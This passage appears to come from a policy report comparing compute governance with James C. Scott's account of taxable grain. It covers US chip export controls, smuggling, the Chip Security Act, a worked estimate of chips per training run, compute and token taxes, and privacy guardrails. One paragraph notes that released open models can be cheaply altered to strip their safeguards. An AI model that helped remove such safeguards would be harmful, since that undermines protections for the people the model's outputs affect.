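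The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can replace most human work, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies in several such scenarios. And people can keep their political power after they stop working. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners even though they don't need them as workers or soldiers, and Carvalho himself thinks that governments could not dismantle the welfare state under present conditions. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and nobody knows whether pensioners' rights would survive if hardly anyone worked.

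### Did later technologies not make everyone richer?

Optimists reply that industrialisation also began badly but eventually benefited most people. In the industrial countries, people became healthier, taller and better educated, and they lived longer.

Acemoglu and Johnson accept this but deny that it happened automatically. In their account, early factories brought long hours, low wages and harsh discipline. Conditions improved from the second half of the nineteenth century, when new technologies created more jobs for ordinary workers and those workers gained bargaining power. The United States, for example, was short of skilled labour, so its manufacturers developed methods that made unskilled workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson think this balance lasted until about 1980, when companies turned back towards automation and unions weakened. Carvalho adds that western governments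 extended the vote and built welfare states partly because they feared revolution.

This is a good answer to the claim that technology enriches everyone in the end, but it also reveals a problem with the authors' own remedy. Workers won their share because employers needed them and governments feared them. If AI means employers no longer need workers, and automated policing means governments no longer fear them, workers will have little to bargain with. Any attempt to redirect AI would then have to succeed while employers still depend on workers. *Position* applies the same reasoning to tax, and urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive to do so.

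## Is computing power legible in the way grain was?

A government that wants to tax or restrict AI needs something it can count. Software is hard to count because anyone with a copy can make another for almost nothing. Many researchers focus instead on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply it, mostly in large data centres. Compute governance means monitoring, allocating, taxing or restricting compute to influence AI.

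### Why researchers think compute is governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding statement of this approach. It argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

Compute is detectable because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, and a lot of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity of around 100 megawatts or more in 2023. Compute is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Algorithms lack this property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Officials can also quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed.

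The supply chain is the most unusual of the four. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre processors. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because so few companies control it that they can block everyone else's access.

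Sastry and colleagues did not take these properties from *Against the Grain*. They do cite Scott's earlier book, *Seeing Like a State*, as evidence that centralised power leads to poor economic decisions. No writer on compute appears to have applied *Against the Grain* by name, so the comparison with Scott's six properties of grain is this report's reconstruction.

| Scott's property | Does compute have it? | Why |
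|---|---|---|
| Visible | Partly | A large data centre is hard to hide, but smugglers can hide chips, and the building does not reveal what the chips are computing |
| Divisible | Yes | Providers sell computing time by the chip and the hour |
| Assessable | Mostly | Chips have known speeds, but an official needs records to learn how much anyone used them |
| Storable | No | Nobody can save an idle hour of computing for later |
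| Transportable | Yes, to a fault | Chips are small and valuable, and customers can use them from another country |
| "Rationable" | Yes | A provider can give each customer a fixed amount and cut it off |

A government could stockpile chips even though it cannot store computing time. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, suggest that a government could use a large public reserve to speed up or slow down AI progress. But chips lose value faster than barley. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a government that spent $100 million on a reserve could buy the same performance for about $34 million three years later.

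Grain and compute also have different kinds of owners. Early tax collectors dealt with thousands of scattered farmers, who could hide some grain or run away but had little say over the rules. Compute belongs largely to a few of the world's richest companies, which are easier to find than farmers but can hire lawyers and lobby the people who write the rules.

Barley had no chokepoint, because farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant the next. A ruler therefore had to go out to the fields every year, whereas a government can act on chips at the factory or the border.

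### What governments count in late 2026

The United States has used that power mainly to keep advanced chips from China, through export controls that it has expanded since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* described the rule as an attempt to use a chokepoint to control AI everywhere. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

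The rule that rescinded it also tightened the controls on China. Chinese companies could previously rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Now a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of smuggling.

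The limit for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Sastry and colleagues wrote, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

Other laws set requirements based on the number of operations used to train a single model. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

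Officials have much more trouble tracking chips after a sale. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, enough to fill fifteen data centres of 100 megawatts each (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). This is one firm's estimate, but *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also describes the smuggling as large-scale.

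The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way to show whether they had been diverted, which could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip itself. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

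In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should call for unannounced ones. A smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can move the chips beforehand, much as farmers harvested some of their crop before the tax collector arrived.

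### How many chips does a training run need?

Anyone who knows a chip's speed can work out how many chips a training run needs. For example, a run might take 10²⁶ operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

- In a day, which has 86,400 seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.
- In 100 days, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives about 29,000 chips.

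The run would cost about $390 million at the rental price Sastry and colleagues used, $5.60 per chip per hour. Few organisations could afford this, and none could easily hide it. The new export rule allows 760 chips, which would take more than ten years to do the same work, so the rule is far stricter than a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

But developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of performance, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. After three years, a developer could train an equally capable model in 100 days with about 3,600 chips, and after five years with about 900. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would miss the model after the first year. (Alexander also reports that AI prices fall by 98 per cent a year, but that is the price of running a finished model, not of training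 one.)

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. Regulators could then keep watching the leading developers even as older capabilities spread. This helps with dangers that come from being ahead of everyone else, but not with a model that can help make a biological weapon, because that model is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap.

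### What plays the part of the potato?

People who wanted to avoid the tax collector could grow root crops, which stayed underground. More efficient algorithms are the nearest equivalent in AI, because they reduce the computing power needed, which is the part of the work that officials can see. Some models have never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the American reporting threshold.

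Compute controls work on an openly released model only before its release. Training the model may require a huge and visible data centre, but once the developer publishes it, anyone can copy it and run it on far fewer chips. They can also alter it cheaply, including by removing its safeguards. In mid-2026, Alexander expected open models to match the strongest restricted ones of the time within six to twelve months.

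Dispersed computing, which splits the work among many smaller sites, has so far been much less of a threat to the controls. The largest successful training run of this kind had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten. Linking ordinary phones and computers would be harder still, and training one leading model might take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

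Controls can also encourage methods of evading them. Sastry and colleagues expect companies that cannot buy the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones, and they warn that controls give China more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its chokepoint.

### Should governments tax compute or tokens?

Simon Johnson, co-author of *Power and Progress*, told the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2026 that a compute tax was "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Michel quotes the remark in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* and rejects the idea.

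The economist Brian Albrecht gives the fullest case against a compute tax in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). He starts from a standard result in economics, that governments should tax final consumption and not the inputs that businesses use. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it would raise the cost of all three. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

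Albrecht also doubts that the tax would raise much money. Spending on compute is small relative to the whole economy, so a government would need a very high rate, and doubling the rate does about four times the economic damage. Unlike a farmer, who could not move a barley field, companies could also build their data centres in Canada or the Gulf.

These are strong arguments against relying on a compute tax for revenue, but they do not answer Johnson, who wants to slow automation. Albrecht accepts that the tax would slow it. He also argues that nobody could define taxable compute without leaving loopholes or taxing every laptop. This argument is less convincing, since export rules already define advanced chips by performance, although some buyers have responded by using chips the rules don't cover.

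Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026) concedes that the tax would have large costs and defends it only as a last resort, for a government whose other taxes already raise nearly as much as they can and whose debts are still growing dangerously.

Other proposals would tax tokens instead. In *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez propose taxing a percentage of the price of the tokens a company sells. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without data centres could share in it. The congressman Greg Casar, who also wants a token tax, notes that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers.

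Irwin, Wu and Barez think that tokens track the value of AI's work better than operations do. Suppose a model writes a website in 1,000 tokens, and its developer then finds a way to produce the same text with half the operations. A tax on operations would fall by half even though the model does the same work, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

But tokens are harder to verify than barley. A litre of barley is the same amount in any village, but the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language. The seller also counts the tokens and would gain by under-reporting them. *Position* proposes that cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers, check the numbers. If they cannot, the government would charge a standard amount based on the model's average use, much as ancient officials set a tax from a field's usual yield. As a last resort, auditors would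 examine how the model generates text.

*Position* calls the tax enforceable but concedes that only the last and most intrusive of these methods would work now. A company that runs an open model on its own machines would have no cloud provider to check it. The proposal also exempts businesses that buy AI for their own use. This answers Albrecht's objection to taxing inputs, but it means a company that replaced its staff with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used. The tax might raise revenue, but it would do little to achieve Johnson's goal of slowing automation.

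### Does legibility protect the public or endanger it?

Scott distrusted legibility because it served rulers. Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode* calls him a self-described anarchist who thought governance itself might be a mistake. Supporters of compute governance, by contrast, want to make AI more legible so that governments can prevent disasters.

Sastry and colleagues share some of his fears. They warn that records of who uses compute could expose private information and trade secrets, and that hackers could exploit a switch that lets officials turn chips off remotely. They add that companies could bend the rules in their favour and that a government could use its control of compute to suppress dissent. Heim and two colleagues, who all worked on the longer paper, write that "some things are better ungoverned".

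They propose five guardrails. Regulators should:

- leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI
- use methods that protect privacy
- restrict compute only where punishing people after the harm would be inadequate
- review the rules at least once a year
- accept legal safeguards, such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers

The first would affect almost no one, because chips for AI data centres made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

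Alexander argues that oversight on this scale would be ordinary regulation. He defends Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would register AI chips, inspect data centres and eventually be able to stop the chips from running. Alexander compares this to American rules on medicines such as Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He says those rules are a nuisance but have not created a police state.

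The comparison shows that inspecting factories need not lead to surveillance of the public, but it understates how much power control over chips could give. A government that could shut down Xanax factories would not gain control over much else. If AI comes to do a large share of a country's work, whoever can switch off the chips it runs on will have far more power than a drug regulator.

Alexander's better argument is that power would concentrate even without oversight. He expects one company would probably win the race to build the most powerful AI, and its government would then share that power or seize it. Compute governance would mostly count the holdings of powerful companies, whereas Scott's early states counted farmers who had little power. Plan A would also make developers publish their methods, so that more countries and companies could compete. But Alexander admits that a government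 might adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new open models, and drop the parts that spread it.

The case for accepting some central control is strongest for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Even then, the guardrail that protects ordinary users will become harder to keep as dangerous models need less compute. Sastry and colleagues would keep it and use the most powerful, regulated AI to build defences against what people can do with unregulated machines. Plan A would go further if production of consumer hardware were on track to reach about twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom. Governments might then cap or tax the production of ordinary computers, or have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI. That would resemble early rulers ordering farmers to grow grain.
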